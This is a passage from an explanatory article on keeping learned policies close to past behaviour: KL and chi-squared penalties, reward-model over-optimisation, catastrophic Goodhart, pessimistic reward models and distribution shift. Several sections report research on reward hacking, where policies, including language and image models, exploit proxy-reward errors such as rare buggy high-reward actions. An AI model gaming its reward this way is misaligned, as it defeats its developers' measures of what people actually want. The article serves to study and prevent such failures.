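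Developers have often weakened the term for reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a coefficient of 0.04 for training on mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 for its first stage and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. Replacing the reference loosens the constraint further, as in the shop's five rounds at λ = 5.

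*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also omits it, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, so there is no learned preference model to become unreliable far from its training data. This is like the shop example when the estimate of 3.0 is right and a tight constraint only reduces the gain. The comparison is weaker for tasks such as programming, where code can pass tests without doing what the user wanted. DAPO's good results are also only indirect evidence for dropping the penalty, because the method changes several other parts of the training.

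Other developers have kept the term. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) uses a KL penalty to keep long training runs stable and periodically resets the reference so that progress doesn't stall. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. Using one coefficient for all prompts has the same drawback as using one λ for both the red light and the motorway.

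## How far the constraint protects against a wrong reward

Suppose that stock and demand stay within the range of the shop's records and every profit estimate is exact, but the proxy reward, weekly profit, does not account for large orders tying up cash needed for wages. A constraint limits the damage by keeping large orders rare. How well this works depends on the kind of error in the proxy reward. Researchers have studied this mainly in language models, where the reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer.

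### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies.

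They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues call this *over-optimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward follows

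best-of-n: d(p − qd)

reinforcement learning: d(p − q ln d)

where p and q are constants fitted to each proxy. With p = 1 and q = 0.25, for instance, best-of-n gains most at 4 nats and has lost the whole gain by 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the gold reward that a policy could reach. Larger policies did not over-optimise sooner, since their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of smaller ones. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a divergence that is safe with one method may be wasteful or harmful with another.

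Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same as without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it suggests that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point without steering it towards better answers.

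Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for the policy's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

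### How much distance the data can support

A proxy that has learned from more comparisons should be safe to optimise further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further. In their simplified model, the true rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them only from M comparisons. If every answer is a candidate for every prompt, a policy within K nats of its starting point can gain at most

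σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2M))

The two limits have separate causes. A distribution K nats away from a bell curve can have an average at most √(2K) standard deviations higher, however much the developer knows. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy can't do better than the best of those, which lies roughly √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average.

With 1,000 comparisons, a divergence of up to 7.6 nats is useful and the gain is at most 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, a thousand times as many, both figures less than double, to 14.5 nats and 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, with proxies trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true gains. The limit explains why gains level off, but not why true reward should fall.

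### Errors with light and heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty is enough to make a flawed reward safe to optimise. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Whether the penalty is enough depends mainly on how often the starting policy produces very large errors.

Suppose first that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ then raises the average of V by 1/λ and the average of X by 4/λ. At λ = 1, the proxy improves by 5 and the true reward by 1, at a divergence of 2.5 nats. At λ = 0.5, they improve by 10 and 2, at a divergence of 10 nats. Four fifths of the apparent improvement is error, but the true reward keeps improving as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues prove that this continued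 improvement occurs whenever V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit.

A quantity is *light-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−x), as x grows. It is *heavy-tailed* if that chance shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as 1/x³ does.

To see what a heavy tail allows, suppose that one very rare order triggers a bug in the shop's accounting software, which records a reward of one million. The clone places this order with probability 1 in 1,000,000, and every other order earns nothing. The expected reward is then 1. If the policy raises the probability to 1 in 10,000, the expected reward becomes 100. The KL divergence is

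0.0001 × ln(100) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00036 nats

λ would have to exceed about 270,000 before the penalty outweighed the gain, and a penalty that strong would hold the policy almost exactly to the clone in every ordinary decision.

With a true heavy tail, a policy can always achieve the same gain in expected reward with a smaller KL divergence by targeting rarer, more extreme rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the policy raises it to 100/t. This adds at least about 100 to the expected reward. The KL divergence is about 0.003 nats for t = 1 million and 0.0000045 nats for t = 1 billion. If the original chance is e^(−t) instead, the same gain requires about 100 nats however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

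Such a policy behaves like the clone almost all the time, so its true reward may be no better than the clone's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Whether it leads to an actual catastrophe depends on what the rare action does and how many decisions the policy makes. A shop that orders once a week would probably never place the buggy order, even if each order had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the buggy one. But in a system that makes a million decisions a day, the clone would take about one such action a day and the policy about a hundred.

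The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary penalised training would more often drive up both the reward and the divergence. They think the danger is greater when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting λ to hold it at a target. Once the policy reaches the cap, it can raise the proxy reward further, with little added divergence, by making its rare exploits more extreme.

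### What two reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The chat model's text is the more relevant sample, because developers start from a model that writes sensibly.

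Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequences received only modest rewards and were extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The accounting bug, by contrast, allowed a large gain with almost no divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

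These results seem to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because independent light-tailed errors shouldn't make the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true reward. The features that raise an answer's score undeservedly may also make the answer worse. The shop's errors are dependent in this way, since the profit formula overrates an order exactly when the order strains the shop's cash. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, while the open ones don't.

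A proxy reward can be right on average at every level of true quality and still mislead. In one example, the proxy scores have random errors only for middling outputs, so the highest scores go to middling outputs and the true reward stops improving.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails. Researchers who train programs on Atari games do this by clipping each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a program that trades shares would stop distinguishing a bad day from a ruinous one.

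### A proxy that works under past behaviour

Kwa and colleagues look at the size and independence of the errors. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024, revised 2025), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start instead from how designers choose a proxy. Designers pick a measure that correlates with what they want in the behaviour they know. In a traffic simulator, for example, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two correlate when ordinary humans drive. A policy trained only on speed makes its cars block the motorway's entrance ramps, which keeps the motorway traffic fast but leaves the cars on the ramps stuck.

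Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, which corresponds to the clone here. They call it *reward hacking* when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. It uses the *occupancy measure* μ, which records how often a running policy meets each pair of input and action, with later steps discounted. The distance between the two policies is the *chi-squared divergence* between their occupancy measures, the sum over all pairs of

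(μ_policy − μ_base)² / μ_base

Writing σ_true and σ_proxy for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, the bound is

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The proof rescales both rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for then has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond the most that the unexplained part can contribute must therefore come from the true reward.

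Suppose that large orders in the shop are worth 2.0 thousand instead of 3.0 after allowing for the strain on cash, and that the other estimates are correct. Under the managers' habits, the correlation between weekly profit and true value is 0.94. The λ = 1 policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1.05 from the clone within a week, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.23 thousand. The actual gain is 0.29 thousand. But if large orders are worth nothing, the correlation is −0.58, so weekly profit is not a proxy in this sense and the theorem doesn't apply. The owner would have to judge the true value of a sample of past weeks to find out which case holds.

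The bound can also be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation below 1 there are problems in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound.

### Why they penalise where the policy goes

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²), so a more reliable proxy needs a weaker penalty. This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty on actions in both the divergence it uses and the distributions it compares.

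Comparing actions can miss harm that builds up over time. Suppose a certain order would make the supplier close the shop's account permanently. Each week, the managers have a 1% chance of placing it and the new policy has a 2% chance. The weekly KL divergence is only 0.004 nats, but over 100 weeks the chance of losing the account is 87% under the new policy, compared with 63% under the managers. Laidlaw and colleagues use a problem of this shape to prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. An occupancy penalty accounts for the extra weeks without a supplier.

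One reason to prefer chi-squared to KL is that it responds more strongly when rare behaviour becomes common. If an input-action pair becomes 100 times more frequent, KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself, 100.

Occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly, so the ORPO algorithm trains a second network to distinguish state-action pairs produced by the learned policy from those produced by the base policy. The algorithm uses the network's output to estimate the ratio of how often the two policies produce a given pair, and subtracts an amount based on that ratio from the reward. It alternates between updating this network and updating the learned policy.

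### Results in four settings

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on a reward. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage from restrictions, and the glucose proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In the RLHF test, a larger reward model supplies the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best setting found for each penalty. Higher values are better, so −1.15 is better than −1.33.

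| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 | not tested |

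Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the base policy. Every penalty prevented this, but a KL penalty on actions brought little or no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and glucose settings. In the glucose setting, penalizing occupancy instead of actions helped much more than using chi-squared instead of KL, while in the pandemic setting the two changes brought similar gains. Comparing actions may not be enough. With a penalty on actions, the glucose policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

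A KL penalty sometimes did better than a chi-squared one. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties that compare only the inputs a policy encounters, and a KL penalty of this kind gave the best result in the pandemic setting, −10.24. Even that result recovers only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

In RLHF the two comparisons are the same, because the model answers each prompt once and has no influence on the next one. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as developers train models on long conversations and tool use. Chi-squared's advantage over KL in this test is 0.13, which is less than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty.

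The table also somewhat overstates how well the penalties work, because selecting the best setting requires knowing the true reward. Someone with only a proxy would have to choose the penalty strength another way. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which makes that choice easier.

### Whether chi-squared escapes heavy tails

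Kwa and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the occupancy proposal, object that a KL penalty has the same weakness whether it compares actions or occupancy. In both cases, a policy can make a rare pair of input and action with an enormous reward a hundred times more common while barely increasing the KL divergence.

Chi-squared does better, as the accounting bug shows. Raising the order's probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.0098, whose square root is 0.099. The reward's standard deviation under the clone is 1,000. If the proxy is almost entirely error, r is close to zero and the recommended λ is close to 1,000, so the penalty is about 99, which cancels the gain.

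The same inequality that proves the lower bound explains this result. If the proxy reward has finite variance under the base policy, its average can rise by at most σ_proxy√χ², so the divergence can't vanish while the gain stays large. Many heavy-tailed rewards have finite variance, including the one whose tail shrinks as 1/t³. But if the tail shrinks as 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite even though the average is finite. Raising the chance of a reward above t to 100/t then requires a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000/√t, which is 0.01 when t is a trillion and keeps falling as t grows. Chi-squared therefore avoids the objection only when the variance is finite.

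Even then, the developer has to know the standard deviation, and a sample of 10,000 of the clone's orders has a 99% chance of missing the one that triggers the bug. If the other orders had a standard deviation of 1, the developer would set λ to 1 or less, and a penalty of at most 0.1 would not offset a gain of 99.

### Making the reward model pessimistic

A different approach is to correct the reward model instead of restricting the policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a KL penalty is a crude way to be cautious, because it rules out good policies that happen to be far from the starting point. Their method, PET, has three steps:

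1. Train an ordinary reward model on the recorded preferences.
2. Repeatedly use best-of-n sampling to find the answers that the reward model rates highest, and lower their scores relative to the answers of a reference policy. At the same time, keep the reward model accurate on the recorded preferences.
3. Train the policy on the corrected reward model.

Suppose the shop's reward came from the managers' comparisons of past orders. Those comparisons include no double orders, so a model that values a double order at 6.0 thousand fits them as well as one that values it at −2.0 thousand. The second step pushes the model towards the lower figure. But pessimism can't correct errors in the comparisons themselves. If the managers judged orders by weekly profit and forgot about cash, the corrected model would still overvalue large orders.

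Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising text, using models with about 1 billion parameters. They used a separate language model to judge how often the policy's summary was better than one written by a person.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to the human summary | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
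| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The KL penalty was essential with the ordinary reward model but made results worse with the pessimistic one. The last row also shows that a policy can move far from its reference without over-optimising. The two best results differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it. The gain was larger in a task of completing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and the ordinary method with a KL penalty scored 91.8.

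Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee applies to policies that choose the best of n samples, provided that the preference data cover those policies and the reward model can represent the true reward. They trained the reward model with n = 64, and a policy with that n is only about 3.2 nats from the model it samples from. The final policy in the table is 114 nats from its reference, so the evidence that the reward model is still reliable at that distance comes from experiments on small models.

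*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but applies it only where the reward seems unreliable. The paper trains image generators, whose rewards are easy to exploit. For instance, a model rewarded for legible text in its images learns to produce noisy images with blurred backgrounds. During training, GARDO compares each image's rank under the proxy reward with its average rank under two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of its batch on the proxy but only 30% on average on the other two gets an uncertainty score of 0.65.

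He and colleagues found that penalising only the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch, was enough to prevent reward hacking. They conclude that penalising every sample is unnecessary and slows learning. GARDO also updates its reference policy from time to time, which loosens the constraint as described earlier for the shop. It gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest. An image that all three reward models overrate escapes the penalty. The method also relies on the reference policy being a sound guide wherever the reward is doubtful, which is a reasonable assumption for familiar inputs but much less so for unfamiliar ones.

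## When future inputs are outside the deployer's control

A behaviour constraint protects the shop only at inputs like those in its records, and future inputs depend partly on things no ordering policy can control, such as customer demand.

### Sorting inputs by what moves them

The share of weeks in which a policy meets input s and takes action a is

d(s) × π(a | s)

where d(s) is how often the input occurs. The constraint acts on the second factor. It can influence the first only through the policy's actions, and only for inputs that respond to them. If the shop's input consists of stock x and demand z, then

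d(x, z) = d(z) × d(x | z)

Orders affect d(x | z), the distribution of stock levels at each level of demand, but not d(z), the distribution of demand. So d(z) is the same for the managers, the clone and any reward-seeking policy.

We can sort the variables by imagining two shops with the same customers, suppliers and weather, one of which orders little and the other a lot. Any variable that ends up different between the shops is affected by orders. Stock and cash would differ, while demand, the season and the wholesale price would not. Recorded sales depend on both demand and orders, because a shop can't sell more than it has, so they understate demand in any week when the shelves ran empty. Over several years, demand may also come to depend on orders, if customers who keep finding empty shelves go elsewhere.

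Bo and Ghassami make the same distinction under the names endogenous and exogenous shift. They count changes in the measuring equipment, such as the shop's new till, as exogenous.

The cause of a change doesn't determine whether the policy can undo it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three origins of unfamiliar inputs: the policy's own unreliable actions, randomness in the environment (including an unusual starting point), and disturbances such as wind or human interference. A robot pushed into an unfamiliar posture by a gust may still be able to step back into a familiar one, but a shop can't restore normal demand by changing its orders. The deployer therefore has to find out both what changes a variable and whether the policy's actions can change it back.

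### Steering back to known inputs

Where actions can move the input back, a policy can learn to return to the records. Ordinary offline methods don't teach this, because they train the policy only on recorded inputs and leave its behaviour elsewhere to whatever the network extrapolates. The method of Mao, Wang and colleagues, SCAS, manufactures unfamiliar inputs for training:

1. Take a recorded input s and the recorded input s′ that followed it.
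2. Add random noise to s, which gives an input ŝ that may lie outside the records.
3. Train the policy so that, according to a learned model of the environment, its action at ŝ leads to s′.
4. Give more weight to pairs in which s′ has a higher estimated value than s, so that the policy returns to good recorded inputs and not just to any of them.

Suppose the shop's deliveries arrive at the weekend. In one recorded week, the shop opened with 100 units, sold 50 and ordered 60, so it opened the next week with 110. SCAS might change the first week's opening stock from 100 to 140. The policy then learns to order 20, because 140 − 50 + 20 is also 110.

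SCAS averaged 67.5 on twelve D4RL datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots, compared with 58.2 for TD3+BC and 39.4 for cloning. On six datasets in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, SCAS averaged 68.5, close to implicit Q-learning's 65.4 but well above cloning's 20.6. Its advantage over TD3+BC varied by robot. On medium-quality records, SCAS scored 102.5 for the hopping robot, compared with 59.3 for TD3+BC, but did slightly worse for a running robot.

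Mao and colleagues also added random noise to the policies' actions during testing, to measure how well the policies withstood disturbances. SCAS lost less performance than the other methods. However, the noise disturbed the robot's own movements, which the robot could correct with further movements.

*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) corrects the robot's actions while it is running. The program converts each camera image into a short list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the nearest one in the demonstrations. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a learned model predicts where the robot's planned actions will take it, and the program adjusts the actions so that the predicted result is closer to a demonstrated one. The model learns from the demonstrations and from runs by half-trained versions of the policy, including failed runs, because these show what happens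 away from the expert's path.

In simulation, Sun and Song kept only a fifth of the demonstrations for each task except Libero-10, where they used all of them. These are the success rates:

| Task | Cloning the expert | Cloning the expert and all runs | Cloning the expert and successful runs | Cloning with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 60% | 79% | 85% |
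| Tool Hang | 27% | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 47% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 50% | 71% | 75% |

Steering improved on plain cloning by 9 to 17 percentage points. Adding the successful runs to the demonstrations achieved part of this gain without steering, 2 to 11 points, but unlike steering, it requires someone to identify which runs succeeded.

Both methods look only a short way ahead. An action can be common in the records and still lead to a situation from which every later action is rare. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares this to a drone flying straight at a tree. Nothing is in its way at the next instant, but by the time something is, the drone can't turn fast enough. The *Lyapunov density model*, which Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Lyapunov Density Models*, deals with such cases by scoring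 each action by the rarest situation it commits the system to:

G(s, a) = max{−ln P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}

P(s, a) is the frequency of the input-action pair in the records, and s′ is the input that follows. A high G means that the system will have to pass through an input-action pair that is rare in the records, however well the policy acts later.

Suppose a large order at the shop's current stock level has a frequency of 0.03, but leaves the stockroom so full that every possible order next week has a frequency of at most 0.0001. A medium order has a frequency of 0.01, and the shop can then keep placing orders with a frequency of at least 0.01 indefinitely. If the owner requires a frequency of at least 0.005, checking only this week's order would allow both. G is 9.2 for the large order and 4.6 for the medium one, and the limit is −ln 0.005, or 5.3, so only the medium order passes.

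Kang and colleagues prove that a system that starts within the limit can stay within it forever, provided that G is correct and every action has a fixed outcome. Errors in a learned G weaken this guarantee but don't remove it. In simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood glucose control, the method improved on limits that consider one step at a time. The threshold had to be chosen carefully, because the hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, and with a very tight one it stood still, staying near the records but not reaching its target.

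### Why steering fails when the change comes from outside

All of these methods rely on some action that moves the input in the right direction. For the shop, the squared error that SCAS tries to reduce has two parts:

(predicted stock − recorded stock)² + (predicted demand − recorded demand)²

The order affects only the first part. The second stays the same whatever the policy does, so training can't reduce it.

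Steering stock back toward familiar levels can even do harm once demand moves outside the recorded range. If a rival closes and weekly demand jumps from 50 units to 300, a policy that has learned to restore familiar stock will sell its 110 units, order another 110, and run out again in under three days. The shop needs an opening stock of around 300, which no manager ever held.

A Lyapunov density model does not help choose an order here either. No recorded week had demand of 300, so P(s, a) is zero and G is infinite for every order. A fitted model would give small positive values for P, but their ranking would depend on extrapolation. The guarantee also no longer applies, because the shop does not start inside the known region. Kang and colleagues define *recoverability* as the largest factor by which actions can increase how often the system's situation appears in the records. During a surge,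 no order can increase that frequency until demand falls on its own.

The surge combines two separate difficulties. One is that no recorded action exists to imitate. A KL penalty averages over recorded inputs:

λ Σ d_log(s) × KL(π(· | s) ‖ β(· | s))

where d_log(s) is the frequency of input s in the log. A surge week has a frequency of zero, so whatever the policy does there adds nothing to the penalty. The shop could calculate the divergence during the surge itself, but β would then be the clone's extrapolation and not a record of anybody's decision.

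The other difficulty is that no action leads back to known inputs. This matters mainly when the log also lacks examples to copy. The shop cannot control a festival that recurs every year either, but if the log contains enough festivals, the policy can copy what the managers did. A robot pushed into an unfamiliar posture has no examples to copy, but it may be able to return to a familiar posture. During the surge, the shop has neither option, so the policy must extrapolate or the shop must hand the decision to a person.

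A constraint can also fail when the log does contain an action for the current input, because circumstances have made that action wrong. Suppose the shop opens with 110 units after a week of ordinary demand, a familiar situation in the log. But the supplier has moved, and deliveries now take three weeks instead of a few days. The managers' usual order will leave the shelves bare, yet the clone still gives it high probability, and the constraint pulls the policy towards it. A check for unfamiliar stock or demand would not detect the problem. If the shop had recorded delivery times, the three-week delay would stand out as new, and the owner would have a chance of noticing that the log had no example to copy.

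### What a demand surge costs

At λ = 1 the shop's policy gains 0.59 thousand a week over past behaviour, assuming the profit estimates are right. Now suppose that surges start to occur in 2% of weeks, that the log contains none, and that each costs the shop 50 thousand because the policy orders badly and the shop defaults on a contract. The average loss is

0.02 × 50 = 1.0 thousand a week

which exceeds the gain by 0.41 thousand. Over 100 weeks the shop gains at most 59 thousand and loses about 100 thousand. An inspector who went through every week in the log would still find the policy exactly where the owner wanted it, at 0.33 nats from the clone.

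A tighter constraint doesn't help. At λ = 5 the gain falls to 0.08 thousand, and the policy still has no example to follow in a surge. If the loss stays at 1.0 thousand, the shop is 0.92 thousand a week worse off. The clone would lose the full 1.0 thousand. The baseline is a manager who has never seen a surge either, but who would notice something odd and telephone other suppliers.

The policy's break-even point is a surge in 0.59/50, or about 1.2%, of weeks, roughly one week in 85. Events this rare are hard to rule out from records. Even if surges had always occurred in 2% of weeks, a log of 100 weeks would have a 13% chance of containing none. A live trial of half a year would have a 59% chance of containing none, and the owner would then see a gain of about 15 thousand and no sign of trouble.

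### Requests to a chat assistant

The developer of a chat assistant doesn't choose what people ask, though the model's answers influence users' later messages. A KL penalty used in training measures the model's departure from the reference only on the training prompts, so it doesn't cover requests unlike any of them. Answers can also go out of date, for instance when a law changes, and the reference then pulls the model towards an answer that used to be correct.

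In chat, unlike in the shop, some users deliberately search for requests that produce answers the developer meant to prevent. The frequencies d(s) then depend on the policy's weaknesses, although the policy doesn't cause the requests in the way that an order causes a full stockroom. A request that leads to a harmful answer may be extremely rare among ordinary users, but someone who finds it can send it a thousand times and share it. The risk depends on the worst input that a determined person can find, so an average over ordinary requests is a poor measure of it. This conclusion follows from how the penalty works rather than from measurements, so it gives no estimate of how often such searches succeed.

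### Road conditions

A car's actions affect its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but not the grip of the road surface. Bo and Ghassami use grip as an example of a hidden condition. A human driver judges it from how the wheels have just slipped, while a cloned policy has only imperfect sensor readings, whose relation to the actual grip can vary between vehicles and with the weather.

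A familiar input can require a different action, as braking on ice shows. A car travelling at speed v on a surface with friction coefficient μ needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that is about 29 metres on dry asphalt with μ = 0.7 and about 204 metres on ice with μ = 0.1. Drivers who leave a gap of 40 metres to a stationary obstacle can stop in time on dry asphalt, but a policy that copies them on ice, with the same speed and gap among its inputs, will not stop before reaching the obstacle.

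The car can't change the icy surface, but by slowing to 32 km/h it could stop within the same 40 metres. Slowing down limits the damage from an external shift, although the input remains unlike those in the records. A good reference policy would include this behaviour if its demonstrators had driven on ice.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from robots, since Bo and Ghassami didn't measure driving on real roads. *DiSA-IQL* (2025) trained a soft robot to reach targets on its left, then tested it on 500 targets on both sides. The robot controls its own shape but not the target's position. Conservative Q-learning, which did better than cloning on several tasks described earlier, reached the target in only 33.2% of these tests. The paper's own method, which accounts for distribution shift, did better, so failure on new target positions was not inevitable.

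In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that the task, the surroundings and the robot's body can all change at once, which makes it hard to tell what the policy has to adapt to. A driving policy faces this problem when the car has worn tyres and is on a wet road it has never driven before.

### Financial markets

Prices are outside a small trader's control, but a fund that trades in large amounts partly influences them through its own orders. A policy cloned from small trades may therefore perform differently when used with a hundred times the money.

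Markets sometimes produce inputs without precedent. In April 2020 a US oil futures contract closed at about −37 dollars a barrel, and a policy fitted to decades of positive prices would have had no example of how to trade at a negative one. Outdated records are probably the more common problem. A recorded trade made money because of how other people were trading at the time. If enough of them start trading on the same pattern, the profit disappears, even though the prices leading up to the trade look the same as before. A constraint that keeps the policy close to successful past trades will then make it repeat trades that no longer make money.

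*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. The paper proves that an agent able to handle a wide range of long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. If the system is too open or unpredictable, or the data too limited, for anyone to feasibly learn such a model, there is no guarantee that an agent will cope with long tasks. The proof covers environments that the agent can observe completely. Traders can't observe each other's intentions, and according to the paper, the limits are likely to be stricter in cases like that. The paper doesn't measure trading performance, and an agent without a guarantee may still do well for a time.

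### A hospital with different patients

A treatment policy affects patients' outcomes but not which patients arrive. Suppose doctors at one hospital give stronger treatment to patients with a high level of lactate, a sign of severe illness, and that 30% of the patients with a certain pulse and blood pressure have a high level. A clone that sees only pulse and blood pressure, and picks the most common action, never gives these patients the stronger treatment, so it is wrong for 30% of them. At a second hospital, the doctors follow the same rule and the clone sees the same inputs, but 70% of such patients have high lactate, so the clone is wrong for 70% of them.

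Bo and Ghassami measured this kind of failure in the hospital test mentioned earlier. They used hourly records of intensive-care patients from several hospitals. The records didn't include the doctors' treatment decisions, so they simulated a doctor who chose one of three levels of support based on the patient's vital signs and earlier lactate level. They then built a test group with longer stays and more cases of high lactate. In a further test, they also changed the errors in the lactate measurement.

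The clones made more errors on the changed group of patients, and their results varied more. When the measurement errors changed, the clone that used the lactate measurement did much worse. This clone would have looked like the better choice at the first hospital, where the measurement was informative. Although the patients' conditions were real, the decisions did not come from actual doctors, so the test shows how a clone can fail after a move between hospitals but does not establish how large the effect would be with doctors' real decisions.

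### Whether varied data make new inputs familiar

Many developers expect the problem to shrink as datasets grow, because they think most "new" inputs are missing only from narrow datasets. Even if one shop's log contains no surge, logs from ten thousand shops will contain many, and a policy trained on them could copy the managers who handled surges well.

Several experiments suggest that policies can cope well beyond their original data. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) used demonstrations of a simulated navigation task that began inside a 1 × 1 metre square, then tested the vehicle from starting points anywhere in a 40 × 40 metre square. A method that used what it learned from the demonstrations to plan ahead coped with far more of the new starting points than one that learned only a policy. *RAD* (2025), which looks up good recorded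 states and steers towards them, did better than its competitors when robots trained on one set of records started from positions taken from another. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) added supplementary demonstrations to a small expert set to widen its coverage, and report greater robustness on simulated robots.

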